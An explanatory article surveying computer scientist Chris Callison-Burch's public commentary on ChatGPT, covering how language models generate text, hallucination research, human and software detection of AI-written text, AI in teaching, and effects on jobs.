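# Chris Callison-Burch's public commentary on ChatGPT and large language models

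## Who Callison-Burch is and how he explains language models

Chris Callison-Burch is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). Since the early 2000s he has worked in natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. His early work was mainly on machine translation. Most of his public commentary dates from after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed requests in fluent prose. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Journalists, teachers, artists and members of Congress asked Callison-Burch, among others, to explain how it works and how far to trust it.

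He holds a named chair in artificial intelligence and teaches the University of Pennsylvania's AI course, which drew about 500 students each fall as of 2023 and more than 600 in fall 2025. His university page lists research awards from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Roblox, and funding from US defense and intelligence research agencies. He was a visiting researcher at Google in 2019 and 2020. Several of the companies that funded him build the kind of system reporters ask him to assess, so his ties to them are relevant to his assessments.

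### GPT-3 and the turn to the public

Callison-Burch has many times told the story of being an early tester of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, before ChatGPT. He told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that he ran it on the problems his recent doctoral students had written dissertations about. It looked as if he could reproduce in a month work that had taken a student five years. He calls what followed a "career existential crisis". In *Alien Minds, Immaculate Bullshit, Outstanding Questions*, a 2023 feature for the alumni magazine The Penn Gazette, the journalist Trey Popp quotes him wondering, "Should I just drop out of computer science and become a poet?" He added that he then trained the model to write better poetry than his own.

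Popp and Callison-Burch's written testimony to Congress, *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright* (2023), both date his first GPT-3 query to June 2021, but his *Research Statement* (2023) dates it to early 2021. Before trying GPT-3, he had used another large model, Google's LaMDA, which Google had not yet announced. GPT-3's breadth seems to have shaken him. Translation, summarization and question answering had each been a research area with its own methods, and one general model had largely absorbed them. He also believed at the time that no university would ever be able to train such a model.

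ChatGPT surprised Callison-Burch less than it did most of his colleagues. He told Quanta that he had not predicted it but was prepared for it. He was on sabbatical when it came out, spending part of the leave at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. He used much of the time to talk to people outside his field, and by his own count made 20 invited talks and panel appearances, for groups including the Society of Composers and Lyricists. He kept doing this after the leave ended. Penn's dental school has offered a session with him titled *Ask an Expert About ChatGPT and Generative AI*, and in March 2026 he took part in the American Museum of Natural History's annual Asimov debate.

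### One word at a time

In mid-March 2023 Karen Rile, who teaches fiction writing at Penn, invited Callison-Burch and his doctoral student Liam Dugan to guest-lecture in her seminar. Callison-Burch used OpenAI's programming interface, which lets software developers send a model some text and get a continuation back. The interface suits teaching because it exposes text continuation, the operation behind everything else a model does.

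That operation goes like this. The model takes the text so far, which at the start is just the user's prompt, and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops at a length limit, or when it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole continuation $w_1,\dots,w_n$ after a prompt $c$ is therefore a product:

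$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid c,\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If an obituary begins "Karen Rile loved to", a model might give "bake" a probability of 0.5, "write" 0.3 and "teach" 0.2 (all the numbers here are invented). It would then produce "write" in about three runs out of ten, even though "bake" is more likely. If "bread" has probability 0.4 after "bake", the pair "bake bread" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding "Prof." before the name changes the preceding text, to the right of the bar, but not the network itself. The probabilities of "bake", "write" and "teach" might then become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

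Popp's article explains all this as a supercharged version of a phone's autocomplete, with an example about the letter q. That passage is the journalist's own, though Callison-Burch used the same comparison in his testimony two months later. There he also showed how much the random draw matters: in one of his printed examples GPT-3.5 had picked the word "accomplished", to which it had assigned a likelihood of under 1%. (He composed parts of the testimony with ChatGPT, as he disclosed in it, so not every phrase there is his.)

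The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the long first stage, the network receives a passage with a word hidden and predicts the missing word. Its parameters (large tables of numbers) are then adjusted to make the correct word more likely. A common measure of the error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the correct word. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the error from 2.3 to 0.7. In March 2023 Callison-Burch told the language columnist Jeffrey Barg, for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What does ChatGPT mean for grammar, cyberbullying, and the future of language?*, that the models had probably learned from about a trillion words of internet text, with both good and bad grammar. He was estimating, because OpenAI had stopped disclosing its training data. He said models learn language in a way that is "100% descriptive", meaning that they learn how people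 write, not how they should write. Chatbots will seldom make mistakes that few people make, but they may pick up common mistakes and slang.

He also brought up Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that imitated whatever people wrote to it and was posting praise of Hitler in less than a day. The example works as a warning about bad input, but Tay learned abuse from its users as they talked to it. ChatGPT gets its prejudices from its training text and, as Popp notes, does not learn from its conversations.

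### The two obituaries

Rile's students saw some of them. When Callison-Burch asked for an obituary of "Prof. Karen Rile", the model described an accomplished academic with an impressive list of invented achievements. When he left out "Prof.", it described a life of baking projects and domesticity. He compared this to an older case, in which a model completed "man is to computer scientist as woman is to" with "homemaker". Such older models typically stored each word as a list of numbers learned from text and solved analogies by adding and subtracting those lists, so stereotypes in the text affected their answers.

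The obituaries are weaker evidence of gender bias than the analogy. The title "Prof." is information, and a good predictor should write more about scholarship when the prompt includes it. A test for gender bias would keep the title the same, change the first name to a man's and repeat the request many times, because any single result may be a fluke. The two obituaries do show clearly how the model fills a gap. It had no information about this Karen Rile, so it supplied the words that usually appear around such a name.

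Another prompt in the class showed how the company had corrected the model. The model completed "All Trump voters are" with "bigots", and then a safeguard added that Trump voters are diverse and that generalizing is dangerous. The insult varied, but the same correction followed every time. Popp later got the same sequence with prompts about Mexican immigrants and Muslim neighborhoods. Evidently the association was still in the network, and the company had added a second layer of training or filtering on top.

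Callison-Burch told a Penn panel in February 2023 that one of the realizations that had changed his thinking was that "a computer program could be racist". He said that as a student he would have thought the idea was nonsense. By the time of the panel, he had done some research on the problem. For a 2021 dataset, he and colleagues at Google had a language model draft biographies of fictional people, which human annotators then revised. The researchers used fictional people so that they could control the mix of genders and nationalities instead of reproducing Wikipedia's.

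### Bending the model: poems and ratings

A prompt changes only the condition in the formula, while fine-tuning changes the network itself by continuing its training, from the pre-trained parameters, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Callison-Burch used about 15,000 poems collected from the Poetry Foundation's website. If the poems average 200 words (a guess), they total three million words, or about three for every million in a trillion-word training text. That was enough to change the style noticeably. Popp found the resulting verse derivative, but also more evocative and even haunting than anything he had seen from standard ChatGPT.

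In Rile's class, Dugan explained that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on human ratings. Annotators ranked four or five of the model's answers to a request from best to worst, and OpenAI retrained the model to produce answers more like the ones they preferred. (Developers usually train a second network to predict the ratings first, because people cannot read enough answers themselves.) Dugan suspected that ChatGPT tended to write tidy five-paragraph essays because the people OpenAI had hired liked them. Callison-Burch added that one could in theory collect separate preferences for college writing and seventh-grade writing.

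This is hard to reconcile with "100% descriptive". Pre-training is descriptive in his sense, but a rater who marks one answer above another is prescribing, and both stages shape the answers users see. He acknowledges this in his remark about seventh-graders. The Inquirer line is best read as describing only pre-training.

For users who will never fine-tune a model, he compared learning to use one to learning the guitar. Anyone can get "super clunky, terrible prose" out of it straight away, he told Popp, but getting it to write well takes practice. He also thought people had to unlearn a habit they picked up from search engines. In 1999 they typed in whole, curious questions, which the search engines could not handle, so they learned to type a couple of keywords instead. Now they could go back to asking full questions. Both comparisons are useful for phrasing prompts but help little with judging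 whether the answers are true, because a guitarist can hear a wrong note, while a reader who needed to ask the question often cannot recognize a wrong fact. Popp constantly found that judging the output took so much expertise that there was little point in asking.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Callison-Burch explains that models generate text from a product of probabilities, which doesn't measure whether the text is true. In his testimony, he went through the errors in a short text that a model had written about him. It had his department right but described him as director of a research group at an institute that had closed years before. "Professor of language processing", "Penn" and the institute's name appear together in the training text, and the model reproduced that association. The model also credited him with work on dialogue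 systems. He marked this as wrong, perhaps a little harshly, since in 2022 he had published a paper on Dungeons & Dragons as a dialogue problem. In May 2023, he advised using these models for creative writing rather than newspaper articles.

Missing knowledge cannot explain another failure, from a video interview with Popp in early 2023. Callison-Burch asked ChatGPT to summarize a 240-word passage from a New York Times article, so the prompt contained all the facts. The summary still attributed a view to the wrong party and, on a critical point, stated the opposite of the original. Popp tried again three weeks later and got a correct summary, but another version generated 30 seconds afterwards repeated the earlier mistake. Microsoft's Bing chatbot made the same mistake.

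By May 2025 Callison-Burch was more hopeful. The Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer had just printed a summer reading list, written with ChatGPT, in which most of the books did not exist. In *More than 2 years after ChatGPT, newsrooms still struggle with AI’s shortcomings*, CNN's Liam Reilly paraphrased him as saying that new research had reduced hallucinations by pushing chatbots to spend more time "thinking" before they respond, though the chatbots were not infallible. Reilly also quoted him as saying that "AI companies need to do a better job communicating to users" about possible errors.

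"Thinking" here means that the model writes out a long intermediate text before its answer. Models trained to do this, called reasoning models, became very good at competition mathematics, although Callison-Burch had listed mathematical reasoning among models' weak points in 2023. The figures available when he spoke did not suggest that reasoning models invent less. In April 2025 OpenAI had tested its newest ones on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly known answers. The hallucination rate was 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini (figures reproduced in Willison, 2025). Willison, a software developer who keeps a widely read blog, doubted that one internal benchmark deserved the headlines it got. o3 also got more questions right than o1, 59% against 47%. If all these figures are shares of the full question set, o3 answered more questions than o1, but a larger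 share of its answers were wrong, about 36% against 25%.

All three are reasoning models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), from the same month as the CNN story, comes closer. It compares models trained to reason using worked examples with the original models they were built from. In all four pairs, the reasoning model had lower average accuracy on two sets of factual questions, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

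The cleanest experiment varies how long the same model thinks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports such a test of 14 reasoning models without web access. On short factual questions, longer thinking raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it thought less. The written reasoning shows how a tentative "maybe in 2005" turns into "I am fairly sure it's 2005", with made-up support in between. Two models improved, but for one of them, Grok-3 mini, 93% of the errors avoided on these questions became refusals rather than correct answers.

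There is a reason to expect something like this. Let $A$ be the true answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, $M$ the trained model and $Y$ what it says after thinking. If $Y$ depends on $A$ only through $M$, then information theory gives

$$I(A;Y)\le I(A;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Thinking can dig out what the model has stored, but it cannot add a birthday that was never there. The bound leaves room for improvement by a model that learns to stop and say it does not know. It also says nothing against thinking as such, and Zhao and colleagues note that switching it on can still beat having none; the extra minutes are what stop paying.

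Work from 2026 complicates this picture but doesn't overturn it. In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking cut the error rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions that could be settled by reading the supplied material carefully, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Longer thinking would probably help with mistakes like the botched news summary, which was a reading task, unlike the invented reading list. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models where their knowledge runs out, reasoning models hallucinated more than others, but a larger thinking budget did not make the problem worse. gpt-oss-20b did better at the medium setting than at the low one, the reverse of what Zhao and colleagues saw in the same model, though at the higher settings it often ran out of room before finishing. *Mitigating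 Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains why results vary like this. On trivia questions, thinking turned some of the wrong answers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, so the net effect depends on which change is more common.

Meanwhile, the models in everyday use have improved. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that the new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of deliberately hard prompts. Longer thinking may have contributed little, because OpenAI ran the release's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, though it is not quite clear whether these included the factuality tests. A month earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reported only a slight gain over GPT-5.5 on conversations that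 users had flagged for errors. So Callison-Burch was right that hallucinations would shrink but not vanish. If Reilly's paraphrase is fair, the cause he gave CNN holds for reading and reasoning but is often wrong for recalled facts.

Models need outside sources for what they do not know, and Callison-Burch's recent research examines systems that search the web for them. In 2023 he had told Congress that researchers were testing whether web search would make models more factual. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten such systems cited. They counted an address as invented if it was dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of addresses met this test. Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, but the method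 could also overstate them, because a real page that had gone dead would count as invented if the archive had never visited it. Systems that search in many steps and write long reports had a higher average rate than those that search once (10.7% against 4.8%), but there were only two of them, and their rates differed widely, at 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line link-checking tool and let three models call it while they worked. Dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. The tool can only establish that a page exists, so somebody still has to read the page to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

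## Detecting AI-written text and using AI in teaching

Reporters have repeatedly asked Callison-Burch whether teachers can tell if a student or a chatbot wrote an essay. He tends to answer with two findings from an experiment his group ran a year before ChatGPT came out. The experiment found that people get worse at recognizing machine-written text as the models grow, but that they can train themselves to get better at it.

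### Where the machine takes over

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), which Callison-Burch wrote with four co-authors, presents the detection of AI-written text as a game. A player reads a ten-sentence passage from a news article, a presidential speech, a recipe or an amateur story, one sentence at a time. A person wrote the first sentence, but a language model usually takes over at some later point and writes the rest. The player has to identify the sentence where the model takes over. Naming the exact sentence earns five points, being $n$ sentences late earns $5-n$, and being early earns nothing.

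The players, 241 students in Penn's AI course, completed 42,165 rounds. The researchers kept 21,646 of these, partly because some students had noticed that they could collect points by always guessing the end of the passage. In the remaining rounds, students found the exact sentence 23.4% of the time and averaged 2.08 points, compared with 10% and 1.31 points by chance. Students probably missed some points because of the game itself and not the quality of the machine text. As a check, the researchers included passages that jump to an unrelated news article, which they expected to be trivial to spot, but students averaged only 2.75 points on them.

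The finding that larger models are harder to detect is weaker than it sounds in interviews. On stories, players averaged 2.26 points against GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and 1.65 against GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). The group then held another round with GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 XL, and found no significant difference between the two. On recipes, GPT-3 was, if anything, slightly easier to detect. Dugan and colleagues suspected that the game couldn't distinguish between the best models because it shows one sentence at a time. In 2025, Callison-Burch said in WHYY's *Can teachers spot AI writing?* that detection became harder "as these AI systems got bigger", but his own experiment supported this only for two sizes of a 2019 model in one genre. Older yes-or-no tests by several groups do suggest the same trend, with people scoring at best 71% on GPT-2 Large,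 62% on GPT-2 XL and about chance on GPT-3.

The finding about training comes from comparing two sections of the course. Students in the first earned the same extra credit however well they played. Those in the second earned credit in proportion to their points and also received a detailed guide to the mistakes models make. Scores rose with practice in the second section (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds played and score) but stayed flat in the first. WHYY credited the reward, but its effect can't be separated from the guide's because the same students received both. Those students also played about three times as many rounds each. In the exit survey, having read the guide was the best predictor of a player's score, though it made only a slight difference.

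Callison-Burch found this reassuring. "Our study gives points of evidence to allay these anxieties," he said in 2023, in Penn Engineering's *Can Humans Learn To Spot Fake Text?* But he added that people learn the errors machines are "currently making". In the game, the useful clues were contradictions, irrelevant sentences and failures of common sense, such as a recipe that has the cook whisk the eggs before cracking them. Bad grammar was the least reliable clue. Looking for mistakes like the one in the recipe would be of little help in spotting text from a current chatbot.

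A newer experiment suggests that the comfort was partly justified. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge whether nonfiction articles were machine-written. Half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four of the judges seldom or never wrote with chatbots. They labeled 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is little better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five used chatbots heavily for writing or editing, and their majority vote was wrong on just one of 300 articles. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. They knew the patterns in the models' writing, including frequent words such as "testament" and "crucial", and they knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than machines do.

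The sample was nine people, and the researchers recruited four of the experts because they resembled an early top scorer. Expertise can also go out of date. One of the five experts caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of o1-pro's. Still, people can evidently learn to recognize text from much better models than those in Callison-Burch's game. Teachers who avoid chatbots are the most likely to be confidently wrong. Callison-Burch told WHYY that "gut instinct is not enough" to declare that a student broke the rules, and the results support him, since the other four participants were confident but did about as well as chance.

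### Testing the detectors

Software was the obvious alternative, and several companies advertised detectors with 99% accuracy, often measured on their own data. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), again including Callison-Burch, built a common test for detectors in *RAID*. They collected roughly 2,000 human-written texts in each of eight categories (news, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, reviews and texts about books) and had 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, write counterparts. Including altered copies, the collection contained about 6.3 million texts.

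A detector scores each text and labels it machine-written if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more machine-written ones. A claim of 99% therefore means little without the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. The researchers set each detector to flag 5% of the human texts and then measured how much of the unaltered machine text it caught. Of the 12 detectors, the commercial product Originality caught the most, at 85.0%. GPTZero caught 66.5%, and the weakest caught 35.0%. The false positive rate of another product, ZeroGPT, never fell below 16.9%.

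These averages slightly understate how well the detectors would work in a school. GPTZero caught 99.4% of the texts from ChatGPT, which students used, but only 24.8% of those from the basic version of MPT, a freely downloadable model that few students have probably heard of. The effect of small edits varied just as much. One kind of edit, which leaves a text looking almost the same, cut Originality's detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3%, but none of six kinds lowered GPTZero's rate by more than 5.5 points. Some edits made some detectors more accurate.

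Callison-Burch's public summaries were blunter than these results. In an April 2024 interview (Pappas, 2024, *Chris Callison-Burch Talks Empowering Tomorrow's AI Engineers*), he said that detectors are good at catching copied-and-pasted text but that "any changes quickly crumble the software's abilities", which was true of some detectors and some changes. In August he said that detectors trained on ChatGPT were "mostly useless" on other models such as Llama (Pappas, 2024, *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*). In RAID, however, a detector trained on ChatGPT's output caught 66% of ChatGPT's texts and 70% of Llama's. He was right that detectors do best on what they have seen, but the detector trained on GPT-2 would have been a better example, since it caught 96% of GPT-2's texts and 34% of GPT-4's. Dugan was milder in WHYY, saying that the detectors were worse than advertised but "better than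 I had originally anticipated". One company wrote to thank Dugan for exposing a weakness, which it had already fixed.

### False accusations

Callison-Burch has been most consistent about the use of AI detectors to punish students. In Axios' *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (September 2024), he said that as a professor he does not want to accuse any student falsely, but that a detector with a low false positive rate misses more machine text. Two months later, he said in Tech Brew's *Do AI text detectors actually work* (2024) that a detector should ideally operate where "it's very unlikely that you would accuse someone falsely of cheating". The RAID paper goes further and opposes using detectors "in any sort of disciplinary or punitive context".

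A small calculation shows why the false positive rate matters so much. Suppose that 1,000 students hand in one essay each, that a machine wrote 100 of the essays, and that the detector catches 90 of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector also accuses 9 of the 900 honest students. With a rate of 10%, it accuses 90 of them, so half of all the accusations are false. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the essays is machine-written, the detector catches a share $t$ of those and its false positive rate is $f$, then the probability that an accused student really used a machine is

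$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

This comes to 91% in the first case and 50% in the second. It also depends on how common cheating is. If a machine wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, then even at a 1% false positive rate about a third of the accused students are innocent. (The example is kind to detectors in holding the catch at 90%, because in practice a stricter threshold lowers it.)

Callison-Burch told WHYY that with 700 students in his class and 5% false positives, he would falsely accuse 35 students. That assumes all 700 are honest, but if a tenth of them had cheated, the figure would still be about 32. His group chose the 5% rate to compare detectors, and a school could choose a stricter one. But students hand in more than one essay, and even with a 1% risk on each, a student who writes ten honest essays has a 9.6% chance of at least one false accusation if the risks are independent.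 They probably aren't, since a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once may well do it again. According to Tech Brew, a 2023 Stanford study found that detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers.

Callison-Burch told Axios that watermarking, in which the developer hides a statistical pattern in everything its model writes, was an "excellent idea". But most AI companies would have to adopt it, and a determined student could download a model that leaves no watermark. He preferred asking students to disclose their use of AI, though he thought it was "still in question" how much use should require disclosure.

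### What has changed since 2024

Detectors improved quickly, first on his own benchmark, RAID. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) invited teams to train detectors on RAID, and nine teams submitted 23 entries. The best caught over 99% of the machine text at the same 5% false positive rate, and 97.7% after the kinds of edits that had defeated detectors a year earlier. But the teams knew in advance which models and kinds of text would be in the test. The data also had giveaways, such as numbered steps in every machine-written recipe but no human-written one. When the organizers removed the worst of these and retrained a simple detector, its score fell from 92.7% to 89.7%. They warned that detectors still did badly on text from models missing from their training data.

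By late 2026, detectors performed very well in tests on wholly machine-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts, as did Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Carbon when the researchers asked it who had written them. Among 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. At Gemini's rate, checking essays from the 900 honest students in the example above would produce about one false accusation for every eleven batches of 900. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on real application essays from before ChatGPT existed.

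Across 61 general-purpose models, skill at this task rose almost in step with overall ability. So although Callison-Burch says the growth in models makes machine text harder for people to spot, it has also produced much better detectors. The "arms race" he describes continues because there is now a market for software that disguises machine text. In the experiment by Russell and colleagues, GPTZero caught every article GPT-4o wrote but only 47% of those o1-pro wrote when instructed to sound human.

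Text that a person and a machine wrote together remains hard to classify. Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 79% of texts in which the ideas were human and the wording had passed through a model, but many of these have no agreed correct label. Desai and colleagues counted a text as machine prose even if a model had only lightly polished it, which in one collection changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's makers apply the label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. In the admissions study, both detectors had higher false positive rates when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use. With both that change and a looser confidence threshold, GPTZero's rate on single essays rose about tenfold.

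Such mixtures are common in schools. In a survey that WHYY cites, 85% of college students had used generative AI for coursework in the past year, but only 19% had used it to write full essays. A central complaint of *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) is that a single score cannot separate a student who used AI for help from one who had it write everything. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) agrees that most detectors struggle with work written jointly with AI, but recommends training and institution-wide rules over a ban. Even the head of GPTZero, Edward Tian, calls a score "a tool in the toolkit and not the final smoking gun" in Michigan Public's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025).

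Callison-Burch's advice not to punish students based only on a detector's result still looks sound, though the best reason for it has changed. In 2024, detectors were often wrong about whether a person or a machine had written a text. The best ones are now seldom wrong when the text is all human or all machine. The difficulty now is deciding how much AI help is too much, a question he left open when he spoke to Axios.

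### Writing, thinking and practice

Penn's professors were arguing about that question within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The university's teaching center called a meeting on 1 February 2023, and so many people came that it split them into three sessions. Callison-Burch, who was there, told Popp it was probably the center's best-attended meeting ever.

At a panel later that month, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording said of students who avoided ChatGPT, "We should give them bad grades." Kording argued that teachers really want students to get the logic and the narrative right and that words are "just the glue", so a chatbot that supplies the words leaves students more time for the rest. The computer scientist Michael Kearns disagreed: "To me, writing isn't some means to an end, or a final artifact." Kearns knew of no substitute for writing as a way to force oneself to think clearly, and expected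 that urging students to use ChatGPT as much as possible would do them a disservice.

Kearns's argument seems stronger, at least for students who are still learning to write. Kording assumes that people can work out the logic before they write, but many people only discover that an argument fails when they try to write it down. Kording's argument is stronger for a student who has already worked out the argument but struggles with English.

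Callison-Burch also called term papers a bad use of chatbots in the 2023 Penn Engineering article, but his reason was that "there's no guarantee of factuality". That objection weakens as models make fewer mistakes, as they have since then, but Kearns's still applies because a chatbot that writes flawless term papers makes it more tempting to skip the thinking.

Callison-Burch mostly recommends learning to use the tools through practice, as in his comparison with the guitar. In April 2024 he advised people worried about their jobs to experiment and find out which of their skills "a machine could never take away". This advice is harder for students to follow, because they may not have developed those skills yet. Bruce Lenthall, the director of the teaching center, thought the appropriate use of AI would vary by course and expected no university-wide rule. He told Popp that help with coding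 might let a chemistry student ask more ambitious questions but keep a computer science student from learning what the course was meant to teach.

### Quizzes and the Learn platform

Callison-Burch's research on teaching mostly avoids this dispute, because the model writes the questions and the student still has to answer them. According to his *Research Statement*, in a 2022 study his group had language models write flashcard-style questions from textbook chapters. A substantial share of the questions were good. More were good when a model summarized the chapter first, and summaries by people worked better still. He then collected hundreds of summaries from students in his AI class and found that the resulting questions varied widely. A 2023 follow-up improved the questions by having a model rewrite bullet points as full sentences.

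Working from a chapter matters because the chapter supplies the facts. In 2023, Popp asked ChatGPT to write quizzes without a source text. Its five questions about a South Carolina governor were all sound, but in a quiz on the history of race relations at Penn, four of the five answers were wrong, and a couple of the questions had no possible correct answer.

Two undergraduates from Callison-Burch's group, Etan Ginsberg and Shriyash Upadhyay, founded a company and built a platform called Learn on this work. Learn generates questions in a course's preferred style, improves them using people's feedback, and brings questions back at intervals, since people remember better when they space out their practice. It also matches questions to each student with item response theory, a standard method in testing. In the simplest version, a student of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty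 $b$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. Each answer improves the estimate of the student's ability, $\theta$, so the software can avoid questions that are too hard or too easy.

Callison-Burch wrote in November 2023 that, in experiments with 1,000 students, Learn raised exam scores and students preferred it to traditional methods. This is encouraging, but he gives no figure for the gain, and the people who ran the company also led the research. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the language model, since spaced practice helps students whoever writes the questions.

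He next wanted to build a full tutoring system for his own courses. The appeal is clear in a class of 700, where few students can get much of a professor's time. Heather Schneps, a senior studying neuroscience at Penn in 2023, got a research opportunity partly through one professor's office hours. She told Popp that chatbots could help many students understand concepts, but hoped that professors would not feel less obliged to answer questions themselves.

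## Jobs, artists' work and the companies that own the models

Callison-Burch's main fear about generative AI is that it will displace work quickly. He raised it on 17 May 2023 at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on copyright. His written testimony warned of possible mass unemployment and saw "a real possibility" that AI could replace a large number of white-collar jobs. He asked whether paralegals would go the way of lamplighters, whose work disappeared when electric street lights replaced gas. By then he had got over his own shock at GPT-3. He told the members that his job was not at imminent risk, but that at its core the subject was "the value of work" (CQ Congressional Transcripts, *House Judiciary Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property and the Internet Holds Hearing*, 2023). He gave no date or number of jobs, so his warning is hard to test as a forecast.

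He was more specific a year later in *Should We Trust AI?*, a June 2024 interview in Philadelphia Magazine. He said that if models can automate many jobs, either people become "twice as productive and get a lot more done" or companies notice that they need only half the staff.

### Twice the output or half the staff

These are the two ends of a range, and demand decides where in the range an industry ends up. Suppose 100 workers make everything that a company's customers want. If productivity rises by a factor $a$ and the amount customers buy by a factor $q$, the company needs

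$$N = 100\times\frac{q}{a}$$

workers. Let productivity double, so that $a=2$. If output doubles too, the company still needs all 100 workers. If output rises 30%, it needs 65, and if output stays flat, 50.

How much more people buy depends mostly on how they respond to lower prices. If prices fall in line with costs and a 1% price cut raises sales by about $\varepsilon$%, then $q=a^{\varepsilon}$ and the company needs $100\,a^{\varepsilon-1}$ workers. It avoids cutting jobs only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 1. (The 65-worker case corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.38.) The same tool can therefore create jobs in one trade and destroy them in another. Even a large rise in demand doesn't help workers if the new method doesn't need them at all. People wanted far more light once it was cheap, but lamplighters were no longer needed to provide it.

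Programmers are the best early test of AI's effect on work, because they adopted the tools sooner than most. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share the firm later had to undo did not rise.

But customers buy released software, not proposed code changes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A company content with its old output could keep just 36 of its 100 developers if coding activity measured productivity, but would need 77 if releases did. Downloads, the closest of these measures to demand, did not rise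 to match, which suggests that people may not want enough extra software to keep every programmer busy. However, downloads would not capture improvements in the programs people already use.

The employment figures suggest fewer staff, at least among beginners. A Stanford study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as customer service and junior coding, had fallen by about 13% since 2022, according to Mustang News, Cal Poly's student newspaper. Recent computer science graduates had an unemployment rate of about 6% in 2025, higher than that of graduates entering other professions, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures cited in MSU Denver RED's *Future-proof*. Daniel Pittman, who teaches computer science at MSU Denver, gave an explanation in the same article that is close to Callison-Burch's second outcome: "We can do more with fewer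 people now". In 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned that the company's corporate headcount would shrink as generative AI spread, according to GeekWire's *Coding is dead*.

AI may not explain all of this. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and were already cutting back in 2022, before AI coding tools were much good, and executives have reasons to prefer AI as the explanation for layoffs. The figures don't amount to mass unemployment, but they fit a slower version of what Callison-Burch feared, in which companies shrink by not hiring and the people harmed are those who never got a first job.

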